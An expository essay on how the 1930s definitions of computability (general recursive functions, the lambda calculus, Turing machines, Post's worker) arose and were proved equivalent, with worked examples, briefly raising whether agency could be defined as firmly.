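# The equivalence of the definitions of computability, and whether agency could be defined as firmly

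## Effective procedures and why they needed a definition

An effective procedure is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow by rote, with pencil and paper, to reach a result in finitely many steps. Long division is an example. Mathematicians used such procedures for thousands of years without an exact definition of them. In the 1930s, several logicians proposed definitions of what effective procedures can calculate. These looked very different but turned out to define the same functions, and nearly everyone in the field now trusts them. Some researchers would like an equally trusted definition of agency, but nobody yet knows whether one is possible.

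These researchers want to give exact definitions to words familiar from ordinary speech. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, usually using some model of those surroundings. Optimization is a process that steers a system into a small set of its possible states, as when someone tidies a room. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's pursuit of some goal explains its behavior. Most people would call a chess player an agent but would hesitate to call a thermostat one, and ordinary usage does not settle whether it is.

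### The informal notion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets out the four conditions in the usual informal account of an effective procedure. The procedure consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each written with a finite number of symbols. Anyone who carries it out without error gets the desired result in a finite number of steps. A human being can carry it out, at least in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil. It requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

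The truth-table test meets all four conditions. It applies to formulas that combine simple statements, such as p and q, using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Such a formula is a tautology if it is true whichever of the simple statements are true. To test "if p and q, then p", one writes a row for each of the four ways of making p and q true or false, and works out the whole formula in each row. The formula could be false only in a row where "p and q" is true and p is false. No such row exists, so the formula is a tautology. A clerk could do this without knowing what the symbols mean. However, the number of rows doubles with each added letter, so a formula with 30 letters needs more than a billion rows. The third condition includes the words "in principle" because the notion of an effective procedure ignores limits on time and paper.

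Logicians usually talk about functions instead of methods. A function pairs inputs with outputs. A total function has a value for every input, while a partial function may have no value for some inputs. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no turns any yes-or-no question about a range of cases into a function. For example, the truth-table test calculates the function whose value is 1 for tautologies and 0 for all other formulas. An algorithm is an effective procedure for finding the values of a function. One function can have many algorithms, as when a person finds 6 × 7 by repeated addition or by counting the dots in a grid. A function is effectively calculable if it has at least one algorithm, whether or not anybody has found it.

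The fourth condition is the weak point in this account because it does not define what counts as insight or ingenuity, although this caused no problems for a long time.

### Why only impossibility results need a definition

Someone who claims that a method exists can prove it by producing the method. Alan Turing's *Solvable and Unsolvable Problems* (1954), an article for general readers, considers the puzzle in which 15 numbered squares slide about in a frame with one empty space, and asks whether there is a systematic way to tell if one arrangement can be turned into another. Turing answered that there are 20,922,789,888,000 arrangements and at most four moves from each, so one can list all the arrangements and their moves, sort the arrangements into classes connected by sliding, and check whether the two are in the same class. This procedure settles the question, though it is useless as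 advice on how to do the puzzle, and Turing admitted that a puzzler might find it insulting. Anybody can see, without a general theory of methods, that the instructions are exact and that they come to an end.

A claim that no method exists is different, because it covers every method anyone might propose. In a crossed-out passage in a draft of the same article, Turing compared the phrase "systematic method" with the word "vegetable". Someone describing a known object can choose another word if "vegetable" fits it badly, but players of twenty questions cannot, because they do not know what the object is. They may end up arguing about whether coal or a virus counts as a vegetable. Anyone trying to prove that there is no systematic method is in the same position. Turing wrote that it "won't do" to have only an ordinary acquaintance with the phrase, because one must be able to say whether any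 proposed method is allowable.

Mathematicians had proved impossibility results long before this. In *Mathematical Problems*, his lecture setting out 23 open problems, David Hilbert (1900) mentioned two examples, squaring the circle and solving fifth-degree equations by radicals. But each problem specified the permitted tools. The first allowed only ruler and compass, and the second allowed only the four operations of arithmetic and root extraction, so the proofs only had to show that those tools were insufficient.

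Procedures are finite texts in a finite alphabet, so one can number them first, second, third and so on. Georg Cantor's work of the 1870s on infinite sets implies that the functions on the whole numbers cannot all be numbered this way. Some functions therefore have no algorithm, whatever the exact definition of an algorithm. But this argument does not identify any such function that anyone had wanted to calculate, and doing that required a definition.

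### Two problems that asked for a method

Hilbert's tenth problem concerns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients whose solutions must also be whole numbers. The equation x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2. The equation 2x + 4y = 7 has none, because the left side is always even. Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given equation of this sort has a solution. Trying all combinations of whole numbers in a fixed order will eventually find a solution if there is one. If there is none, the search goes on forever without establishing that no solution exists.

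The other problem is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem", which Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann stated in a 1928 textbook. It concerns first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there is". A formula is valid if it is true whatever its predicates mean and whatever objects they apply to, as with "for every x, either x is F or x is not F". Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a procedure that decides, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula is valid. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic. If a theory has finitely many axioms, a statement follows from them exactly when the formula "if all the axioms hold, then the statement holds" is valid. A decision procedure for validity would therefore determine whether any given statement follows from the theory's axioms. It would also determine whether the theory is consistent, since one could check whether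 a statement and its negation both follow.

Here too, half of the answer was already known. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid formula has a formal proof, so a clerk who writes out all possible proofs in order will eventually reach a proof of any valid formula. But a clerk who hasn't found a proof yet can't tell whether the formula is invalid or its proof is still to come.

Logicians solved special cases throughout this period, such as the case of formulas that contain only one-place predicates like "x is red" and no relations like "x is less than y". In each case they wrote down the method, and nobody needed a definition of "method" to accept it. Others suspected that the general problem had no solution but did not know how to begin a proof. One of them, the mathematician John von Neumann, wrote in 1927 that "no clue whatsoever exists" as to how such a proof would go, according to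 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*. Hilbert held that a proof of impossibility settles a problem as well as a solution does, but he seems never to have considered that this problem might end that way.

It did, in 1936, when Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proved that there is no decision procedure for first-order logic. Each first had to say exactly what a procedure can calculate. Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, was open about the order of business: he proposed a definition to correspond to a "somewhat vague intuitive notion", and then used it to exhibit a problem that no calculable function solves. He also explained why the word "calculable" carries the whole weight. Take the function whose value at n is 2 if there are positive whole numbers with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, and 1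 if there are none. That function exists whatever the truth about the equation may be, so a request for a function alone would be trivial. The work lies in finding a way to calculate it. (Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s supplied a very short one: the value is 2 for n = 1 and n = 2, and 1 from there on.)

Hilbert's tenth problem was settled in 1970, when Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that the method Hilbert asked for does not exist. The proof rests on a theorem, stated in ProofWiki's *Definition:Hilbert 23/10*, that Diophantine equations can describe every set of numbers that an effective procedure can list. Some of those sets have no decision procedure, so the equations have none either. The theorem makes sense only with an exact definition of what a procedure can list, which nobody had in 1900.

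### A definition that leaves something out

To support such proofs, a definition must include every function that a person could calculate by rote, because any function it leaves out might be the one that solves the problem. The class now called the primitive recursive functions shows how a promising definition can fail.

The class begins with some trivial functions on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on: the constant 0, the successor function, which adds 1 to its input, and the projections, which pick out one of several inputs and ignore the rest. Two operations build new functions from old. One is substitution, which feeds the outputs of some functions into another. The other is primitive recursion, which defines a function h from two functions f and g that one already has:

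h(x, 0) = f(x)

h(x, y + 1) = g(x, y, h(x, y))

The first equation gives the value at 0, and the second gives each later value in terms of the one before it. A function is primitive recursive if one can build it from the trivial functions by using the two operations finitely many times.

For addition, let f return x unchanged and let g add 1 to the previous value. The equations become x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. To find 2 + 3 one unwinds them:

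2 + 3 = (2 + 2) + 1 = ((2 + 1) + 1) + 1 = (((2 + 0) + 1) + 1) + 1 = 5

Once addition is defined, multiplication needs only x × 0 = 0 and x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x, so 2 × 3 becomes ((0 + 2) + 2) + 2 = 6. Repeated multiplication gives powers in the same way. The calculation always ends because y counts down to 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), the class contains virtually all the functions on whole numbers that ordinary mathematics studies.

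Hilbert saw in the 1920s that the primitive recursive functions do not include every calculable function. Addition, multiplication and exponentiation begin a sequence in which each operation repeats the one before, and every operation in the sequence is primitive recursive. If the position in the sequence is also an input, the resulting function of three inputs is plainly calculable, since one can write out the definition of the required operation and then apply it. In 1928 Ackermann published an exact version of this function with a proof that it is not primitive recursive. With the operations numbered from 0 and all three inputs equal, his function gives 0 + 0 = 0, then 1 × 1 = 1, then 2² = 4. When the inputs are all 3, one starts with 3 and three times raises 3 to the power of the latest result, which gives 27, then 7,625,597,484,987, and then a number with more than 3.6 trillion digits.

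The Hungarian mathematician Rózsa Péter found a simpler function of the same kind in 1935. It has two inputs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of the Ackermann and Péter functions* gives its equations as

π(0, y) = y + 1

π(x + 1, 0) = π(x, 1)

π(x + 1, y + 1) = π(x, π(x + 1, y))

To find π(1, 1), one needs π(1, 0) first. The second equation makes that π(0, 1), which is 2. Then π(1, 1) = π(0, 2) = 3. Each use of the equations either lowers the first input or keeps it and lowers the second. The first can drop only finitely often, and between two drops the second can fall only finitely often, so the calculation always stops. The early values look harmless:

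| x | π(x, y) | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y + 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | y + 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2y + 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2^(y + 3) − 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 |
| 4 | a tower of powers of 2, minus 3 | 13 | 65,533 | 2^65,536 − 3 |

The last entry has 19,729 digits.

The proof that π is not primitive recursive compares other functions with the rows of this table. Each of the trivial functions stays below some row. If the functions used in a substitution or a primitive recursion each stay below some row, the resulting function stays below a row somewhat further down. So every primitive recursive function of one input stays below a fixed row at every input. If π were primitive recursive, π(y, y) would be too, so there would be some k with π(y, y) < π(k, y) for every y. Taking y = k would then give π(k, k) < π(k, k), which is a contradiction.

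It is less clear than textbooks suggest that anyone took primitive recursion seriously as a definition of "calculable". Corduan (2024) writes in *computability, arithmetic* that it briefly looked like a reasonable candidate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Hilbert introduced Ackermann's function as part of an attempt to prove Cantor's continuum hypothesis, and he and his colleagues counted more complicated recursions as legitimate from the start. Gödel precisely defined the class in 1931, three years after Ackermann's proof. Judging by these dates, the "candidate" is largely a teaching device, though it is still true that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive.

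Adding a third operation, the kind of recursion that Ackermann and Péter used, would still leave out some calculable functions. The definitions would still be finite texts, so a clerk could list those that define functions of one input and call the functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Let d(n) be fₙ(n) + 1. The clerk can calculate d(n) by rote, by finding the definition numbered n, working out the function's value at n and adding 1. But d is not on the list, because it differs from each fₙ at the input n. This argument requires only that the clerk can list the definitions and that every listed function has a value for every input. Any class with both features therefore leaves out some calculable function, however many operations one adds. The definitions that succeeded in the 1930s avoid this problem because the procedures they describe need not always halt, so some of them calculate only partial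 functions.

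## Recursive functions, lambda calculus and Turing machines

The definitions that succeeded came from people working on different problems. Stephen Kleene, a student of Church's, gives their order in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*. He investigated Church's notion of lambda-definability between 1931 and 1933. Gödel's notion of general recursiveness followed in 1934, and Turing's machines in 1936. Gödel's definition is the closest of the three to primitive recursion.

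### Deriving values from equations

In 1931 Gödel showed that one particular formal system of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute a certain statement, provided the system meets a condition slightly stronger than consistency. In lectures at Princeton in 1934 he wanted to extend this result to formal systems in general. He required that a finite procedure could check whether a formula in such a system is an axiom and whether it follows from other formulas by a rule. That raised the question of which functions a finite procedure can calculate, and he knew that some of them are not primitive recursive.

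The French logician Jacques Herbrand had privately suggested a definition to Gödel. A function is recursive if it is the only solution to a set of equations, which may combine it with other functions in any way. But equations can have exactly one solution without providing a way to calculate it. Gödel therefore made the definition stricter by requiring that one can derive each value of the function from the equations by fixed rules.

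The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modern version of his definition. Write S for the successor function, so that the numerals are 0, S(0), S(S(0)) and so on. A system is a finite set of equations built from numerals, variables and function symbols. Two rules produce new equations:

- In any equation, put a numeral in place of every occurrence of a variable.
- After deriving an equation that gives the value of a function for particular numerals, put that value in place of the function expression on the right-hand side of another equation.

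A function f is general recursive if there is a finite system from which one can derive f(n) = m exactly when m is the value of f at n. The definition for several inputs is the same. Addition needs two equations:

add(x, 0) = x

add(x, S(y)) = S(add(x, y))

Since 2 is S(S(0)) and 1 is S(0), the calculation of 2 + 1 runs as follows:

| Line | Derived equation | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add(S(S(0)), 0) = S(S(0)) | 2 for x in the first equation |
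| 2 | add(S(S(0)), S(y)) = S(add(S(S(0)), y)) | 2 for x in the second equation |
| 3 | add(S(S(0)), S(0)) = S(add(S(S(0)), 0)) | 0 for y in line 2 |
| 4 | add(S(S(0)), S(0)) = S(S(S(0))) | value from line 1 put into line 3 |

Line 4 is 2 + 1 = 3.

These two equations are a primitive recursion, but the definition does not require that form. Péter's three equations for π also qualify without change. So does a system in which two functions depend on each other, such as φ(0) = 0, ψ(x) = S(φ(x)) and φ(S(x)) = S(ψ(x)), where φ doubles its input.

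This freedom also allows systems that define no function. The equations φ(x) = 0 and φ(x) = S(0) contradict each other, and φ(x) = φ(x) alone doesn't determine any value. These cases are easy to recognize, but no general recursive function can decide for every system whether it defines a total function. If one could, a clerk could use it to list the systems that do, and then construct the function d of the diagonal argument from that list. The function d would then be general recursive but missing from a list of all general recursive functions, which is a contradiction.

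Church, who used a slightly different version of Gödel's definition, noticed a related difficulty. To find a function's value, one writes out the derivable equations in a fixed order until the one that gives the value appears. Church granted in a footnote that a reader might not accept this as an effective calculation without a constructive proof that the equation will appear, and he left the meaning of "constructive" to the reader.

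### The least-number operator

Textbooks later replaced Gödel's equations with Kleene's form, which adds one operation to primitive recursion. Kleene later noted that this operation goes back to a function in his dissertation, where he developed the arithmetic of whole numbers inside Church's system of logic. He compared several definitions of recursiveness in *General recursive functions of natural numbers* (1936).

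The operation is the least-number operator, written μ. For a function f of two inputs, μy f(x, y) is the least y for which f(x, y) = 0. To find it, one calculates f(x, 0), f(x, 1), f(x, 2) and so on, and stops at the first zero.

Let f(x, y) be the difference between y² and x, ignoring the sign. For x = 9 the values are 9, 8, 5, 0, so the search stops at y = 3, the square root of 9. For x = 10 they are 10, 9, 6, 1, 6, 15, and they keep growing. A person can see that no zero is coming, but nothing in the instructions ends the search. The operator therefore produces a partial function, defined only for 0, 1, 4, 9 and the other squares. An instruction to stop once y reaches x would make the function total and also primitive recursive, because a search with a limit fixed in advance never leads outside that class.

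A search can also fail when a zero exists. If f(x, 0) has no value, a clerk who works in order never reaches f(x, 1), even if f(x, 1) is 0. Under the exact definition, μy f(x, y) therefore equals z only if f(x, z) = 0 and f(x, w) has a nonzero value for every w below z.

The partial recursive functions are those built from the constant 0, the successor function and the projections by using substitution, primitive recursion and the least-number operator finitely many times. Despite the name, many of them are total, and the total ones are exactly the general recursive functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* reports that some authors keep every function total by allowing the least-number operator only when its search succeeds for every input. But then nobody has a general method for checking whether a proposed search is allowed.

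Addition requires no search, so its definition by primitive recursion serves unchanged, and 2 + 1 takes a single step from 2 + 0:

add(2, 1) = S(add(2, 0)) = S(2) = 3

### The lambda calculus

Church invented the lambda calculus as part of a foundation for logic, not as a definition of calculability. He published the system in 1932 and 1933 and hoped it would escape the paradoxes of set theory. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi*, Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, another of Church's students, proved in 1935 that every formula is provable in it, including the false ones. Church kept the part that deals only with functions, which is consistent. Kleene had already found that this part could express a surprising range of functions on whole numbers, and early in 1934 Church proposed that it could express all the effectively calculable ones.

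A mathematician who writes f(x) = x² gives the squaring function a name. The notation λx.x² describes the same function without naming it. The pure calculus has no squares or numbers, only variables, brackets and the sign λ. Its expressions, called terms, come from three clauses:

- Every variable is a term.
- If M and N are terms, so is (MN), the application of M to N.
- If x is a variable and M is a term, so is (λx.M), the function that returns M for the input x. Forming it is called abstraction.

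Every term stands for a function of one input, which may itself be a function. A function of two inputs is a function that takes the first input and returns a function that takes the second. M N P is short for (M N) P.

Calculation consists of applying a single rule, beta-reduction, which turns (λx.M)N into M with N substituted for x. The substitution skips any x that belongs to another λx inside M, and it sometimes requires renaming a variable first. For example, λx.λy.x takes an input and returns a function whose value is always that input. Applying it to y without renaming would give λy.y, which returns whatever it is given. Renaming the term's y to z first makes it λx.λz.x, which gives the correct result, λz.y.

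A term is in normal form when the rule no longer applies to it. Church and Rosser proved that a term has at most one normal form, apart from the choice of letters, so the order of the steps cannot change the answer. Some terms have no normal form. Substitution in (λx.xx)(λx.xx), for example, gives back the same term every time, so the calculation never ends, like the search for the square root of 10. The problem Church proved unsolvable in 1936 was deciding whether any given term has a normal form.

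To calculate with numbers, one needs terms that represent them. The Church numerals are

1 = λa.λb.ab

2 = λa.λb.a(ab)

3 = λa.λb.a(a(ab))

and so on. The numeral for n takes a function a and an input b, and applies a to b n times. Church's list began at 1 because his rules of 1936 allowed λa.M only if a occurs in M. The natural choice for 0, λa.λb.b, breaks that rule, which logicians later dropped.

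The successor function has to apply f once more than n does, so it is

succ = λn.λf.λx.f(n f x)

For the input 2, three reductions give 3. The equals sign marks a place where the term for a numeral replaces its name:

succ 2 → λf.λx.f(2 f x)

= λf.λx.f((λa.λb.a(ab)) f x)

→ λf.λx.f((λb.f(fb)) x)

→ λf.λx.f(f(fx))

The last term is the numeral 3 with f and x as its letters in place of a and b. For addition, one applies f n times and then m times more:

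plus = λm.λn.λf.λx.m f (n f x)

The calculation of 2 + 1 takes six reductions:

| Term | How |
|---|---|
| (λm.λn.λf.λx.m f (n f x)) 2 1 | the starting term |
| (λn.λf.λx.2 f (n f x)) 1 | 2 for m |
| λf.λx.2 f (1 f x) | 1 for n |
| λf.λx.2 f ((λb.fb) x) | 1 written out, f for a |
| λf.λx.2 f (fx) | x for b |
| λf.λx.(λb.f(fb)) (fx) | 2 written out, f for a |
| λf.λx.f(f(fx)) | fx for b |

A function F on whole numbers is lambda-definable if there is a term that yields the numeral for r when applied to the numeral for m, for all m and r with F(m) = r. Multiplication can be defined by the term λm.λn.λa.n(ma), which is even shorter than the one for addition. Subtracting 1 needs a much less obvious term, which Kleene found.

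### Turing machines

Turing began his work on the *Entscheidungsproblem* with real numbers. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) defines a number as computable if a machine can write down its decimal. Turing's first example was a four-state machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. Such a machine succeeds only if it never stops printing digits. Turing left every other square of the tape free for rough notes that the machine could erase. The version now in textbooks, which has one kind of square and a halting state, owes much to changes that the American logician Emil Post made in 1947.

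A Turing machine has a finite number of states and an unlimited tape divided into squares. Each square holds one symbol from a finite alphabet that includes a blank. The machine scans one square at a time. Its instruction table is a function from the current state and scanned symbol to the symbol to print on that square, a move of one square left or right, and the next state. Turing defended these operations by describing a person who calculates with pencil and paper.

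The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a four-state machine for addition. A row of n + 1 strokes, written as 1s, represents the number n, so the number 0 is a single stroke. The symbol 0 is the blank, and one blank separates the two numbers. In the table, "0, R, q₂" means print 0, move right and enter state q₂.

| State | Scanning 0 | Scanning 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ | – | 0, R, q₂ |
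| q₂ | 1, R, q₃ | 1, R, q₂ |
| q₃ | 0, R, q₄ | 1, L, q₃ |
| q₄ | – | 0, R, halt |

For 2 + 1 the tape starts with three strokes, a blank and two strokes, and the machine scans the leftmost stroke in state q₁. Bold type marks the scanned square:

| Steps taken | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | q₁ | **1** 1 1 0 1 1 |
| 1 | q₂ | 0 **1** 1 0 1 1 |
| 2 | q₂ | 0 1 **1** 0 1 1 |
| 3 | q₂ | 0 1 1 **0** 1 1 |
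| 4 | q₃ | 0 1 1 1 **1** 1 |
| 5 | q₃ | 0 1 1 **1** 1 1 |
| 6 | q₃ | 0 1 **1** 1 1 1 |
| 7 | q₃ | 0 **1** 1 1 1 1 |
| 8 | q₃ | **0** 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 9 | q₄ | 0 **1** 1 1 1 1 |
| 10 | halt | 0 0 **1** 1 1 1 |

Four strokes remain, which represent 3. The machine erased one stroke, filled the gap between the two numbers with a stroke, then went back and erased another. The table works for any two numbers, since the blocks for n and m together contain n + m + 2 strokes, and removing a net one stroke leaves n + m + 1, which represents n + m. This process looks nothing like the substitutions of the lambda calculus, where the numeral 2 is an operation that applies a function twice rather than a row of marks on a tape.

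Machines can also run forever. If a machine's rule for scanning a blank in state q₁ is to leave it blank, move right and stay in q₁, then on an empty tape the machine moves right without end.

### The universal machine

The addition machine can only add, but Turing showed that a single machine can do the job of any other if its tape carries a description of that machine. He wrote state number i as the letter D followed by i letters A, and symbol number j as D followed by j letters C. Suppose the blank is symbol 0 and the stroke is symbol 1. The entry for q₁ in the addition table says that in state 1, scanning symbol 1, the machine prints symbol 0, moves right and goes to state 2. This entry becomes DADCDRDAA. Semicolons separate the instructions. Turing then replaced each letter with a digit, 1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D and 5 for R, which turns this instruction into 313235311. A whole table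 becomes one long number, so every machine has its own number.

The universal machine starts with such a description on its tape. To the right of it, in the same letters, it writes the successive configurations of the machine it imitates. Each configuration records that machine's tape, its state and the position of its scanned square. In every round the universal machine

- finds the state and the scanned symbol in the latest configuration,
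- compares them with the beginning of one instruction after another until it finds a match, and
- copies out the configuration again with the changes that the instruction orders.

All this takes only finding, comparing, copying and erasing letters, and Turing had already written tables for those tasks. Even if the imitated machine has a million states, the universal machine needs only its own fixed table, because the other machine's states are strings of letters on the universal machine's tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that almost every modern digital computer also follows this basic plan, with a memory that holds both instructions and data and a mechanism that reads and carries out the instructions.

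The universal machine also shows why the diagonal argument does not refute this definition. It can be used to build a machine that takes a number n, runs machine number n on the input n and, if that run halts, adds 1 to the result. This new machine has its own number, k. If it halted on the input k, its output would be 1 greater than itself, so it never halts on k. The diagonal function is therefore on the list, as a partial function that is undefined at k.

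We cannot solve this problem by excluding the runs that never end, because no machine can tell, for every n, whether machine n halts on the input n. Suppose some machine could. The diagonal machine could use it first, and print 0 whenever the run would never end. The diagonal machine would then always halt, but for its own number it would again have to print a number 1 greater than the one it prints, which is impossible.

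Turing proved a very similar result, that no machine can determine for every machine whether it will ever print a 0. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when that machine ever prints a 0. A machine that decided provability could therefore be used to determine whether any machine ever prints a 0, which he had proved impossible. So if machines can carry out every effective procedure, the *Entscheidungsproblem* has no solution.

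### Post's worker

Post had worked on the same decision problem around 1920, using systems of rules for rewriting strings of letters. Post (1936), in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, describes a worker who moves along an endless row of boxes, each either empty or marked with a stroke. The worker can mark an empty box, erase a mark, move one box right or left, and check whether the present box is marked. The worker follows a numbered list of directions. At each direction, the worker either marks, erases or moves and then goes to a specified direction, checks for a mark and goes to one of two directions depending on the result, or stops. The worker's place in the list corresponds to the state of Turing's machine, and the boxes correspond to Turing's tape with a two-symbol alphabet. The journal received the paper in October 1936, a few months after Turing had submitted his, and its editor added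 a note that Post had written it independently. Post knew Church's paper, however, and wrote that he expected his formulation to turn out logically equivalent to recursiveness, though he did not prove it there.

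## How the three definitions were proved equivalent

The equivalence proofs form a cycle. Every lambda-definable function is Turing-computable, meaning that some Turing machine calculates it. Every Turing-computable function is general recursive, and every general recursive function is lambda-definable. A function that meets one of the three definitions therefore meets the other two. Turing proved the first two steps in *Computability and λ-definability* (1937) and took the third from a 1936 paper by Kleene.

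Church and his students began proving definitions equivalent before they knew of Turing's machines. In a 1935 letter that Kleene later quoted, Church recalled that Gödel had found lambda-definability "thoroughly unsatisfactory" as a definition of effective calculability. Church had offered to prove that lambda-definability included any definition Gödel proposed that seemed even partially satisfactory. Gödel gave such a definition, general recursiveness, in his 1934 lectures. Church credited Kleene with the proof that every general recursive function is lambda-definable, and Rosser with an earlier proof for a looser form of the calculus. Church and Kleene proved the converse independently at about the same time. Turing learned of this work as he was finishing his own paper, and in August 1936 he added an appendix that outlined a proof, in both directions, that computability by his machines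 is equivalent to lambda-definability.

### From lambda terms to machines

Rewriting a lambda term means finding, copying and replacing strings of symbols, which a Turing machine can do. The lambda calculus has infinitely many variables but a machine has a finite alphabet, so in the appendix to *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) the variables are x, x′, x″ and so on, which need only two symbols.

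The appendix deals with sequences of 0s and 1s. To find the nth digit, the machine writes down the term that defines the sequence, applied to the numeral for n. It then produces, one after another, all the terms that can be reached from there by the rules of the calculus, and compares each with the numerals 1 and 2. The calculus of 1936 had no numeral for 0, so 1 represents the digit 0 and 2 represents the digit 1. When the machine finds a match, it prints the digit and goes on to n + 1. One of the two numerals must turn up because the term defines the sequence, and only one can because Church and Rosser proved that a term has at most one normal form.

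This search is very wasteful, since the rules also allow beta-reduction to be applied backwards. Kleene described a more direct procedure, which repeatedly applies beta-reduction at the leftmost possible place. In the looser calculus, which allows λx.M even if x does not occur in M, whether the calculation ends can depend on the order of the reductions. For example, the leftmost reduction of (λx.y)((λx.xx)(λx.xx)) gives y in one step, while repeatedly reducing the part on the right never ends.

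Turing's 1937 paper gave the full proof for functions on whole numbers, using the looser calculus. Every function definable in the stricter calculus is trivially definable in the looser one. The rest of the cycle leads from the looser calculus back to the stricter one, so Turing also had a new proof that the two define the same functions.

### From machines to arithmetic

General recursive functions work on numbers, so the second step needs a way to describe a machine's tape by numbers. Turing used a single large number for the whole configuration. The idea is easier to follow with two numbers, L and R, and a tape that contains only 0s and 1s, where 0 is the blank. R is the binary number whose lowest digit is the scanned symbol and whose higher digits are the symbols to the right of it. L is the binary number formed by the symbols to the left, with its lowest digit next to the scanned square.

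Suppose L = 2 and R = 3. In binary these are 10 and 11, so the tape reads 1 0 **1** 1, with the scanned square in bold. If the machine writes 0, R becomes 2. If it then moves right, the square it has just written becomes the lowest digit of L, so L doubles to 4. R loses its lowest digit and halves to 1. The tape now reads 1 0 0 **1**.

In general, let s be the scanned symbol, w the symbol that the machine writes over it, and l the lowest digit of L. A move to the right gives

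new L = 2L + w

new R = (R − s)/2

and a move to the left gives

new L = (L − l)/2

new R = 2(R − s + w) + l

The addition machine described earlier, which starts on 2 + 1 with the tape **1** 1 1 0 1 1, becomes a calculation with numbers:

| Steps taken | State | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q₁ | 0 | 55 |
| 1 | q₂ | 0 | 27 |
| 2 | q₂ | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | q₂ | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | q₃ | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | q₃ | 3 | 7 |
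| 6 | q₃ | 1 | 15 |
| 7 | q₃ | 0 | 31 |
| 8 | q₃ | 0 | 62 |
| 9 | q₄ | 0 | 31 |
| 10 | halt | 0 | 15 |

The final 15 is 1111 in binary, which is four strokes, and four strokes represent 3.

One can number the states, with 0 for the halting state, and pack the state, L and R into one number, for example 2^state × 3^L × 5^R. Let c(x, t) be this number after t steps on the input x. Then

c(x, 0) = start(x)

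c(x, t + 1) = next(c(x, t))

This is a primitive recursion. The function "next" only has to check whether a number is odd or even, double, halve, and pick one of finitely many cases from the machine's table. The least-number operator then finds the first t at which the state is 0 (t = 10 in the example), and another primitive recursive function reads the result from R. A tape with more symbols needs a base larger than 2, but nothing else changes.

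In the 1936 appendix, Turing used a next-step function of this kind to translate machines directly into the lambda calculus. The numeral for n applies a function n times, so applying it to the next-step term and the number of the starting configuration gives the number of the nth configuration.

### Kleene's normal form theorem

Kleene proved a general version of this result for Gödel's systems of equations in 1936 and improved it in *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers* (Kleene, 1943). There is a primitive recursive function U and a primitive recursive relation T with the following property. A function φ of one input is partial recursive if and only if there is a number e such that, for every x,

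φ(x) ≃ U(μy T(e, x, y))

The sign ≃ means that both sides have the same value or neither has one. The same statement holds for functions of several inputs, with a separate T for each number of inputs (ProofWiki, *Kleene's Normal Form Theorem*).

Here e is the number of a program, and T(e, x, y) holds if y is the number of a written record of a finished calculation by that program on the input x. U extracts the result from the record. The table above is such a record. To check it, one confirms that the first line is the right starting configuration, that each later line follows from the one before by the machine's instructions, and that the last line is the first in which the machine has halted. The length of the record limits this work in advance, so the check is primitive recursive, and only the search for y is open-ended.

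A calculable function therefore never needs more than one unbounded search, however many its original definition contains. Only e changes in the formula from one function to another. With e as a second input, the formula defines a single partial recursive function that can compute the values of any other, much as one universal machine can simulate any machine.

Kleene pointed out that the same method applies directly to lambda-definability and Turing machines. The record is a series of reductions for lambda-definability and a series of configurations for Turing machines, and only T and U have to change. The method also works for Post's worker, and for any later definition under which a primitive recursive test can check a finished calculation line by line.

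Kleene also had to deal with two versions of Gödel's rules, one that allows replacing equals by equals on either side of an equation and one that allows it only on the right. He noted as a curious fact that the hard part was proving that the freer rules define at least as many functions. The freer rules allow more derivations, and one has to show that no two of them give different values for the same input.

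### From recursive functions to lambda terms

Given the normal form theorem, the last step of the cycle requires only showing that lambda terms can carry out primitive recursion and one search. Kleene said he thought of the theorem while working on this step, because he already knew how to do both with lambda terms.

The hardest part had been to subtract 1. A Church numeral applies a function a given number of times, which suits addition but offers no obvious way to remove one application. Kleene found the solution in a dentist's office in early 1932. He represented triples of numbers by lambda terms and built a term that turns (a, b, c) into (b, c, c + 1). Applied again and again to (1, 1, 1), it gives

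(1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5), …

These triples begin with 1, 1, 2, 3, so the nth triple begins with n − 1, except that 1 counts as its own predecessor because the numerals began at 1. When Kleene showed this to Church, Church said he had almost convinced himself that no term for the predecessor existed.

A similar device handles primitive recursion in general, although Kleene's original method was less direct. Each step needs both the previous value and the number of steps already taken, so the term carries the two as a pair. For the factorial, the pair starts at (0, 1) and each step turns (y, v) into (y + 1, (y + 1) × v). This gives (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 6) and (4, 24), where the second number in each pair is the factorial of the first.

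For the search, Kleene built a term he called the perpetual motion function. Given a test and a number k, it reduces to k if k passes the test. Otherwise it reduces to the same term applied to the test and k + 1. If no number passes, the reductions never end.

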